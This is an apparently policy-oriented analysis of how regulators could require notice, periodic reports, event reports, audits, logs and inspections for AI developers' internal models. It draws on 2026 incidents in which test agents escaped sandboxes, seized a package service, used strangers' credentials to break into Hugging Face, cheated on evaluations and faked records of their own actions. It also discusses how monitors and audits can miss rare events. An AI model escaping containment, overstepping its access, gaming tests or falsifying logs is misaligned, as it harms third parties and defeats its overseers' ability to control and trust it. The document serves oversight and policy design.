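A reporting rule could require notice before anyone runs a covered configuration, periodic reports on how a developer uses such configurations, and reports of particular events. The table shows one workable design.

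| | Advance notice | Periodic report | Event report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A plan to run a covered configuration or change its isolation | A fixed date, or a change that makes the last report out of date | Reasonable belief that a listed event has happened |
| Content | The model, the missing safeguards, every network route, and who can stop the run | Current risks, evidence that the safeguards work, and failed escape attempts | What happened, in which configuration, who was affected, and whether the run has stopped |
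| Recipient | The authority | The authority, with a public summary | The authority and any outsider affected |
| Deadline | Before the first run | Every three months, or within 14 days of a major change | Hours or days, depending on the event |

### Advance notice

A drug company may start a trial 30 days after sending its plan to the US Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. A month's wait before every hacking test would be too slow for AI companies, but with a notice and no waiting period, the authority would still know which model is running, which safeguards are missing and whom to call. One notice could cover a whole series of runs, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a single benchmark.

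The developer should have to file a new notice after changing the isolation or repairing a failure. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to file one before it restarted its hacking tests on July 7. It would have had to explain in writing how agents had taken over the old package service and why the rebuilt one was safe, and writing that explanation might have done more good than any official's response to it.

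Notices miss dangers that the developer does not foresee, such as the May 8 escape attempt in ordinary training.

### A standard for periodic reports

State laws require large developers to summarise their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months, but largely let them decide what to include. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a standard that would let developers use one report for the California, New York and EU rules. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

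Under the standard, a developer asks three questions about each internal system:

1. Is it riskier than every system the developer has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards (the standard's example is a helpful-only model), or come from a new kind of training that makes harmful goals harder to rule out. If not, the developer need not report on it beyond any existing legal duties.
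2. Has something undermined the last safety case? This includes a significant, unforeseen incident. If so, or if there is no safety case yet, the developer sends the regulator a new or updated one. Updates are due within 14 days.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer files a routine report, which may largely repeat the previous one.

The standard covers released models that staff run with reduced filters, so it would have applied to the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the July test. It also avoids part of the baseline problem because it compares a prototype with the developer's other products. But a company whose public models had weak safeguards would have less to report.

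Each report covers the danger that a model does harm on its own initiative and the danger that an employee or contractor misuses or steals a model. For both, the developer discusses means, motive and opportunity. A model's means are its abilities, including the ability to evade monitors. Evidence about motive includes tests in which the model has a chance to misbehave and appears to be unwatched. Opportunity depends on permissions, monitoring and isolation. In a report on its prototype, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was safe to run a very persistent model, skilled at hacking, next to a package service connected to the internet.

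The developer must also list the misbehaviour it has seen, including unauthorised actions that a model only attempted. This threshold is deliberately low, and the May 8 escape attempt would meet it. Reports should include the strongest arguments against their conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Details of the defences against insiders go in a confidential annex because they could help a malicious employee.

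Two parts of the standard look too lenient. It treats a system prompt update as a minor change that does not by itself bring a system into scope, even though OpenAI's production prompt and harness sharply reduced attacks outside the task. Its test for internal use is also only whether that use adds meaningful risk compared with AI systems and tools that are already public. This comparison works for misuse, because a criminal could use a public tool instead, but it works less well for runaway agents. Hugging Face would not have been any safer because equally dangerous products existed elsewhere.

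A regulator would also struggle to check what the developer wrote. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since California already makes them publish a safety framework. That is not very reassuring, because a framework describes a company's procedures and doesn't show whether a particular report is accurate. The paper also does not estimate how many staff and how much time reporting would require.

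### Four thresholds for event reports

Periodic reports are too slow for an escape in progress. A rule that requires reports when certain events occur needs a threshold, and the 2026 incidents show that where lawmakers set it matters a great deal.

| Event | Physical harm | Unauthorised access to a third party | Any boundary crossing | Failed attempts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack on OpenAI's package service, May 8 | No | No | No | Yes |
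| Use of a stranger's Hugging Face login, May 13 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service, June 26 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious code rejected by a maintainer, AISI test, July | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A rule that requires reports only for physical harm produces few reports and few disputes about what counts, but it would not have covered any of these events.

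Unauthorised access to a third party is a much better threshold because it is fairly easy to recognise and an identifiable victim needs to know about it. However, the June takeover, which was the clearest warning before the July attack, would not have met this threshold.

A rule that required developers to report every boundary crossing would have covered the takeover, if the rule counted it as a crossing when a model seizes administrator rights over a service it may use only as an ordinary client. The developer would also need to have stated in advance which systems each agent could use. Otherwise the developer could argue afterwards that the agent had never crossed a boundary.

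Including failed attempts gives the earliest warning. FAS, a science policy organisation also known as the Federation of American Scientists, takes a similarly broad approach in its proposal for a national reporting hub, which would cover both AI incidents that caused harm and hazards likely to cause it. The cost is volume. In AISI's hacking evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs. At that rate, an evaluation with 20,000 runs would produce

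20,000 × 0.126 = 2,520 attempts.

Not all of these would be escape attempts, but even a small share of them would overwhelm an authority that had to open a file on each.

The rule could therefore require a report within a day or so for access to a third party, and within 72 hours for other boundary crossings. The developer would log failed attempts and summarise them in its periodic report, unless an attempt revealed a serious new weakness or the same behaviour returned after a repair. OpenAI is developing a similar scale for its own staff. The triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

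### Clocks in other industries

Reporting deadlines in American cybersecurity law start fairly late. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. The federal cybersecurity agency must issue rules to implement the Act, which does not cover events that only threatened to compromise a system.

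The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company must decide without unreasonable delay, but it still has some control over when the four days start.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing rules require reports at a much earlier stage. A plant operator has at most an hour to report a declared emergency and eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented certain safety systems from working, even if nobody needed them at the time. It must also file a detailed written report within 60 days. A similar AI rule would cover a broken sandbox even if no agent had left it.

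Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and some near misses, including certain cases in which pilots had to obey a collision warning to avoid a substantial risk of a crash. NASA collects voluntary reports of lesser problems through its Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes identifying details. A pilot who files within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

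Nuclear operators can meet reporting deadlines measured in hours partly because engineers have spent decades listing what counts as a failure. AI developers have no comparable list. A first AI rule should therefore require developers to report a few facts quickly and submit their analysis later.

### The dates of summer 2026

The hypothetical deadlines below show when reports would have been due if a rule had started the clock at each point. They do not mean that any law required OpenAI to report then. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on July 11, and the company locked out the last agents on July 13.

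| Start of the clock | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team sees forbidden internet access | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| June 27: staff trace an alert to the hacking test | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
| July 5: staff find that agents had taken over the package service | July 8 | July 12 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | July 23 | July 27 | August 4 |

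If the reporting period had started with the June 27 alert, a report due within 72 hours would have reached an authority 11 days before the breach, and one due within 15 days would have arrived during it. If the period had started on July 5, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen three days before the breach, on the day agents got back onto the internet, and the 15-day deadline would have fallen a week after the attack ended.

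The choice of trigger matters more than the length of the deadline. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings a report forward by 12 days, while moving the trigger from July 20 to June 27 brings it forward by 23. If the duty began only on July 20, even an instant report would have come a week too late to stop the attack. A 15-day report based on the May observation would have arrived 20 days before a 72-hour report based on the June alert.

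An early reporting trigger has to apply while responders still have incomplete knowledge. On June 27, the responders knew that agents were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network, but not that agents had gained administrator rights, which OpenAI discovered on July 5. A rule limited to third-party access would not have applied to what they saw, but a rule covering boundary crossings or failed attempts probably would have, if reasonable belief was enough to trigger it.

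### Acting on a report

A report on June 30 would not have prevented anything by itself, because OpenAI's on-call staff had the same facts on June 27 and decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

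An official might have done no better, because the 11 days before the breach included the July 4 holiday weekend and a short notice about agents leaving each other messages could have seemed odd but unimportant. To act on the notice, the authority would have needed someone on duty who understood hacking tests and could ask whether the run was still going and who had checked the package service. It would also have needed the power to order a pause.

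Lawmakers could rely less on an official's judgment by requiring the developer to stop the run when it files a report. The run could resume only after a senior manager had explained in writing what had failed and how the company had fixed it. This rule would interrupt some harmless tests, but it would also have taken the decision in June away from the on-call staff, which might have been the most useful effect of any reporting rule.

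### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored it. The bill would make the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring covered companies to report incidents and to be able to shut their systems down.

A company would have 15 days to report after becoming aware of a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

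- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

These thresholds are lower than California's, and only the category for deaths and damage requires harm. But the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have counted. OpenAI's critics could argue that the intrusion was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. However, the bill does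 not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments.

The definition of a covered company is also a problem, because the company must offer the technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never offered its prototype to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale in July 2026, so if the revenue test applies to each model separately, Sol could not have met it before 2027. The department could change these definitions by rule.

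Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach fits the bill's terms poorly because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The published draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so Lieu's office probably wrote the exclusion without this case in mind. A simple fix would be to exclude only behavior whose effects stay inside the test environment.

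The shutdown provisions would require a company to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities. If the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

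These provisions, like SB 1047's shutdown requirement, would have made little difference in June, because OpenAI's staff could already stop the test. The emergency power requires a covered incident, so it would not have applied to a structured test.

By late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members took office on January 3, 2027. If Congress does not pass it by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican like Lieu's co-sponsor, also backed a kill-switch duty and hoped for a bipartisan AI bill in the same period.

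### Two other House bills

Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, two days before the first alert at OpenAI. It would require developers to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable incident has happened. The department would also decide which models and developers to cover.

Moran's bill fits the events of 2026 much better than Lieu's. It covers a model's attempts to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, whether or not they succeed. Its exception for tests applies only if a test designed to produce the behavior was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in production. ExploitGym was not designed to make agents take over a package service. If Commerce had covered the prototype, a report based on the June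 27 alert would have been due on July 4, a week before the breach.

The bill also requires developers to report near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or someone outside the company prevented it. The maintainer who rejected malicious code in AISI's test is an example of such an outsider, though a case like that would be reportable only if the danger were serious enough to threaten national security or public safety.

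The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act takes a third approach by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no injury or happens during a test. That would very likely cover the July intrusion, although the bill does not define loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the bill's sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

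### Over-reporting

A broad rule can produce too many reports. Moran's bill, for example, covers capabilities as well as events, including the ability to speed up serious hacking operations. Most new frontier models might qualify, and Commerce would receive reports about abilities it already knew of.

Developers could group similar events into one report that lists how many there were and explains the pattern. Minor flaws could go to a voluntary system instead. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would create one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a national database of AI flaws. A voluntary system would not be enough for boundary crossings, because companies have the most reason to stay silent about their worst failures.

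### Incentives not to look

A reporting duty that begins when a company learns of an event rewards companies for monitoring less. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a September letter in which ten House members noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the compromise for a week and argued that voluntary self-reporting was not enough. Anthropic found its April intrusion only in July, when it searched its old records.

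American health privacy rules offer a partial answer by treating an organisation as knowing about a breach as soon as any member of its workforce knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar AI rule, OpenAI could not have argued that the reporting period began only when its leaders understood what the on-call staff had seen. The rule would also need to require monitoring of covered runs, since nobody can judge diligence without records.

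Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Moran's bill would bar courts and agencies from using a report against the developer that filed it. They could still use evidence from elsewhere, and officials could use the report to deal with a danger. That protection makes sense for near misses but is harder to defend when a model has already broken into someone's systems. Aviation's exclusion of accidents and crimes is a better precedent for those cases.

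### Leaks of vulnerabilities

An early report may describe a flaw that attackers could still use. OpenAI told the maker of its package software about the June flaw on July 6. A full technical report on June 30 would have put the method in government files while the maker's other customers were still exposed.

The first report should describe what the model achieved but not how to repeat it. The developer should send the technical details to the software's maker immediately. California already requires officials to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Moran's bill would exempt reports from public-records laws, but it would also require Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. A summary would serve them just as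 well. Delaney and colleagues also advise companies deciding what to publish to consider that misbehaving AI systems might read it.

### Warning the victims

A report to an authority may not reach the people under attack. Lieu's bill would require a company that receives an emergency order to notify the system's operators and users, but not outsiders whom the system had harmed. Moran's bill would not require anyone to warn victims.

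Victims may not find out about an intrusion unless someone tells them. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion into its systems. European data protection law already separates an organisation's duty to report a personal data breach to the authority, generally within 72 hours, from its duty to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

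AI rules should require developers to warn the affected party directly as soon as they reasonably believe that their model has entered someone else's systems or used someone else's credentials, even if they do not yet know how. In May, such a rule could have led OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that agents were using login tokens they had found exposed online. Hugging Face might then have searched for other exposed tokens and cancelled them before July, when agents used the same kind of credential in their attack.

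## How outsiders could check compliance

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators checking on internal models. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied and penalises any breach. But whether the law covers an internal model can depend on how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and what staff use it for. Only the company knows these facts, and the regulator may have no power to demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

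Released models are easier to monitor because customers complain about them and researchers, journalists and competitors examine them. Internal models get none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper point out that under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a company could run a powerful internal model for years without joining the federal testing programme. Officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

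When a model escapes, its victims may see the damage without knowing whose model caused it, as Hugging Face did for a week in July 2026. Governments may also learn of an incident only if the developer tells them. Anthropic told the US State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website between May and August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

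A law can require companies to disclose information instead of leaving regulators to find it themselves. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If the law covered companies based on their spending, the regulator could also question a large developer about all its models without first proving anything about a particular one.

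The table compares the main ways of checking what a developer claims.

| Means | What it can show | Who controls access | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies the law covers | The state | New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Outside audit | Records and controls within the audit's scope | The company, within limits the law sets | Illinois requires audits from 2028; California has new rules for auditors |
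| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and daily work | The company | Anthropic and OpenAI have made pledges |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider knows | The employee | California protects some safety staff |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Recorded runs, changes and alerts | The company, unless an outsider holds a copy | Proposed |
| Inspection | The test environment itself | The authority, if it has a right of entry | Standard at nuclear plants, proposed for AI |
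| Government model testing | A model's abilities and tendencies | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Voluntary agreements |

### Registration and audits

New York's law requires large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. California has no such requirement, so its officials have to identify the developers on their own. This is a small disadvantage because few companies are large enough to qualify. Officials already know about OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't know which models and test environments those companies are running.

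The risk summaries that developers send to the states fill only part of this gap. Kwon and Casper note that the laws require summaries but not the evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs behind them. Officials can share a summary with other agencies but have no independent technical way to check it. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring the underlying data, setting criteria for an adequate assessment and deciding in advance which reported risks lead to further action.

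Auditors could check the summaries on the state's behalf. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. According to CIO Dive, in September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. These laws should make auditors more trustworthy, but SB 813 adds a separate chapter to the state's code, and SB 53 still doesn't require audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded two months later that California still needed to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

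What an audit finds depends on its scope. A review of OpenAI's products would have missed the package service in its research sandboxes. Even with full access, an auditor who reads a sample of test runs will probably miss rare events. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 of those runs would include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

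An auditor would need to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding a problem. Auditors would therefore have to search all the records with software and read the suspicious ones, as Anthropic did. This method is fallible, because METR used a model for most of its reading and the model made mistakes.

An auditor also needs a standard. On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when companies train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists several that an auditor could check directly. Agents should have only the access they need, infrastructure should be used for only one run, and network traffic should go only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. Leaders should be satisfied with the risk assessment before a run starts or resumes. OpenAI's package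 service would not have met the infrastructure practice, because thousands of agents shared it.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

Outside evaluators embedded in a company can see problems as they arise. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, more than a month after the attack. An embedded evaluator might have seen the June 27 alert when it came in and asked why the test was still running.

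The company decides which outsiders to admit and what they can see, and it can withdraw a voluntary pledge. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that METR gets computing credits from the companies it works with, while groups without such a relationship often can't get full access. She proposes a network of research institutes with their own computing power and steady funding from governments and philanthropists. This would make the checks more independent, but the institutes would still need a legal right to enter companies that refused to admit them.

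Evaluators may also become sources of evidence against the companies they evaluate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, included the evaluator METR in the investigation it opened into AI companies in 2026. The FTC has good reason to want METR's evidence, but companies may let evaluators see less if investigators can later demand the evaluators' notes. Legally requiring companies to grant access would reduce this problem.

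Employees can see things that a company hides from outsiders. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations. However, its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained OpenAI's package service might not qualify, and neither might the staff of an outside tester such as Irregular. The version of New York's law that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026 had no equivalent protections.

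Whistleblowing also requires someone to recognise the problem, and OpenAI's on-call staff did not see the danger in June. It is more useful for exposing decisions that staff believed were wrong or reports they knew to be false.

### Logs and inspection

Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of changes to their systems, evaluations and incidents, with periodic access for regulators. A company could make such a log tamper-resistant by giving each entry a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint of entry *n* would also depend on the one before it:

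fingerprint(*n*) = H(fingerprint(*n* − 1), entry *n*),

where H is the function that calculates the code. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day, it can't later change an old entry without producing a mismatch.

This proves that nobody has edited the log since the outsider received the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true or complete. Some of the July agents faked records of their own actions, so agents must not have access to the software that writes the log. An inspector could look for missing runs by comparing the computing time in the log with the total that the data centre used. The comparison would expose a large hidden evaluation but probably not a small one.

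Inspectors can also examine the systems that the records describe. At American nuclear plants, inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector at an AI company could try to open a connection from inside a sandbox, check which credentials the agents hold, and ask staff to stop a test run and time how long it takes. These checks would have been especially useful between July 4 and 7, when OpenAI was rebuilding its package service. These checks require people who understand AI infrastructure, and governments struggle to recruit them. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

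### Government testing

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn of 2026. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the last three signed in the spring of 2026 and supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

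These agreements give officials access to the configurations that release rules tend to miss. However, developers take part voluntarily and can leave. CAISSI also has little capacity. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Mexican outlet's version of an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the time, CAISSI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

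Outsiders can't judge the government's wider testing programme either. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that in August the White House did not disclose even when companies would start using its unpublished framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the text to write its own rules. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result.

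Britain's AISI lost early access to some American models in September. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release and said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had dropped the request. AISI therefore needed the developers' consent and, for a few weeks, the American government's as well. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model there, but that would not cover prototypes that developers never sell.

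Even a tester with complete access to a model learns little about the environment where its developer runs it. If OpenAI had given CAISSI its prototype without any safeguards in June, the centre might have found that the model was persistent, good at hacking and inclined to break out when a task was impossible. But it would have learned nothing about the flaws in OpenAI's package service, the login details that many runs shared or the staff who let the test continue after an alert, which were all at OpenAI.

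An inspector could approve a sandbox without knowing that the next model could defeat it. A regulator therefore needs both the sandbox inspection and the model's capability test results to judge whether that sandbox can contain that model. Government testers need inspection too, since AISI's July tests let agents act on the live internet.

### The White House accord

In the accord they signed with President Trump in September, six companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Officials met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up a safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal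 standards are due by January 31, 2027, and an independent board committee is supposed to review compliance by then.

Under the accord, companies promise to use outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and its wording on unexpected access describes the July attack well. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the milestones gives officials or the public a right to see the findings. The auditors must also be hired a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may start work without definite standards to check against.

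The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Its AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is due to send the president recommendations in February 2027. In October, the task force told companies they had a duty to report security incidents, but did not say how it would monitor compliance or what penalties would apply.

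The accord may still have some legal force. In the United States, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises about privacy and security as deception. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it could face an FTC case on the same grounds. A company that made no public claims would be safer, so companies have a reason to say as little as possible about their compliance.

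### Investigations after the event

The FTC's investigation became public on September 30. On October 14, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

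The investigation avoids the circular problem because the FTC has authority over most businesses. The FTC can demand records without showing that a model exceeds a computing threshold or that anyone has deployed it. It is less clear what the FTC can do with those records. To prove that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A hacking test that harms another company would be an unusual case under that rule.

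The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order, then seeks fines if the company violates it. The order itself may still be valuable, because FTC orders in data-security cases have often required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer could make audits mandatory without a new law.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. He has also said that logs of the incidents showed the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. This second claim is hard to reconcile with METR's findings about July, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

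Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, Axios reported. A Senate inquiry can compel documents and testimony and make them public, but it can't fine a company. Its main use is to establish facts for legislation.

### Computer-crime law and civil liability

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would have had an obvious case. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. One of its offences requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff did not mean to enter Hugging Face's servers, and a model isn't a legal person whose intentions a court could judge. Britain's Computer Misuse Act presents a similar obstacle because it requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

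A prosecutor could argue that a company intends what its agents do if it launches them knowing that they will attack outsiders. This argument would be weak for what happened in July, because the staff who saw the June alert knew about misuse of an internal service, not about attacks on other companies. It will be stronger against a company that runs a similar test after the incidents of 2026, though knowingly taking a risk is not the same as intending the result.

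The American law also lets victims sue, but they must show the same kind of violation. It also expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely mainly on state negligence law and prove that OpenAI's lack of reasonable care caused its losses. The alerts in June would help, and the October practices may help later victims show what reasonable care requires. However, many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may be one.

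Clayton described a simpler standard in an October interview quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Taken literally, this would be strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Courts already apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The victim would not have to prove what was wrong with a sandbox it had never seen, but would still have to notice the attack and find out whose model carried it out.

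### Penalties

Kwon and Casper list fines that rise with a company's revenue as one option for enforcement. Suppose that a company earns $20 billion a year and can save $5 million by skipping proper isolation, and that regulators have a 10% chance of finding out. Under SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a violation, the expected fine is

0.10 × $1 million = $100,000,

so breaking the rule pays unless the state can count about 50 separate violations. If the maximum is 3% of revenue, as under the EU's rules for AI models, the expected fine is

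0.10 × 0.03 × $20 billion = $60 million.

A fine that large would deter the company even if the chance of detection fell to about 1%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and no fine deters a company that is sure it won't be caught.

Kwon and Casper also mention blocking a company's releases until it proves that its internal models comply, though this could widen the gap between internal and public models. Their other option is to make executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting what internal models can do or how the company uses them. That would make signing a false report much riskier. It would not have applied to the misjudgment OpenAI's staff made in June.
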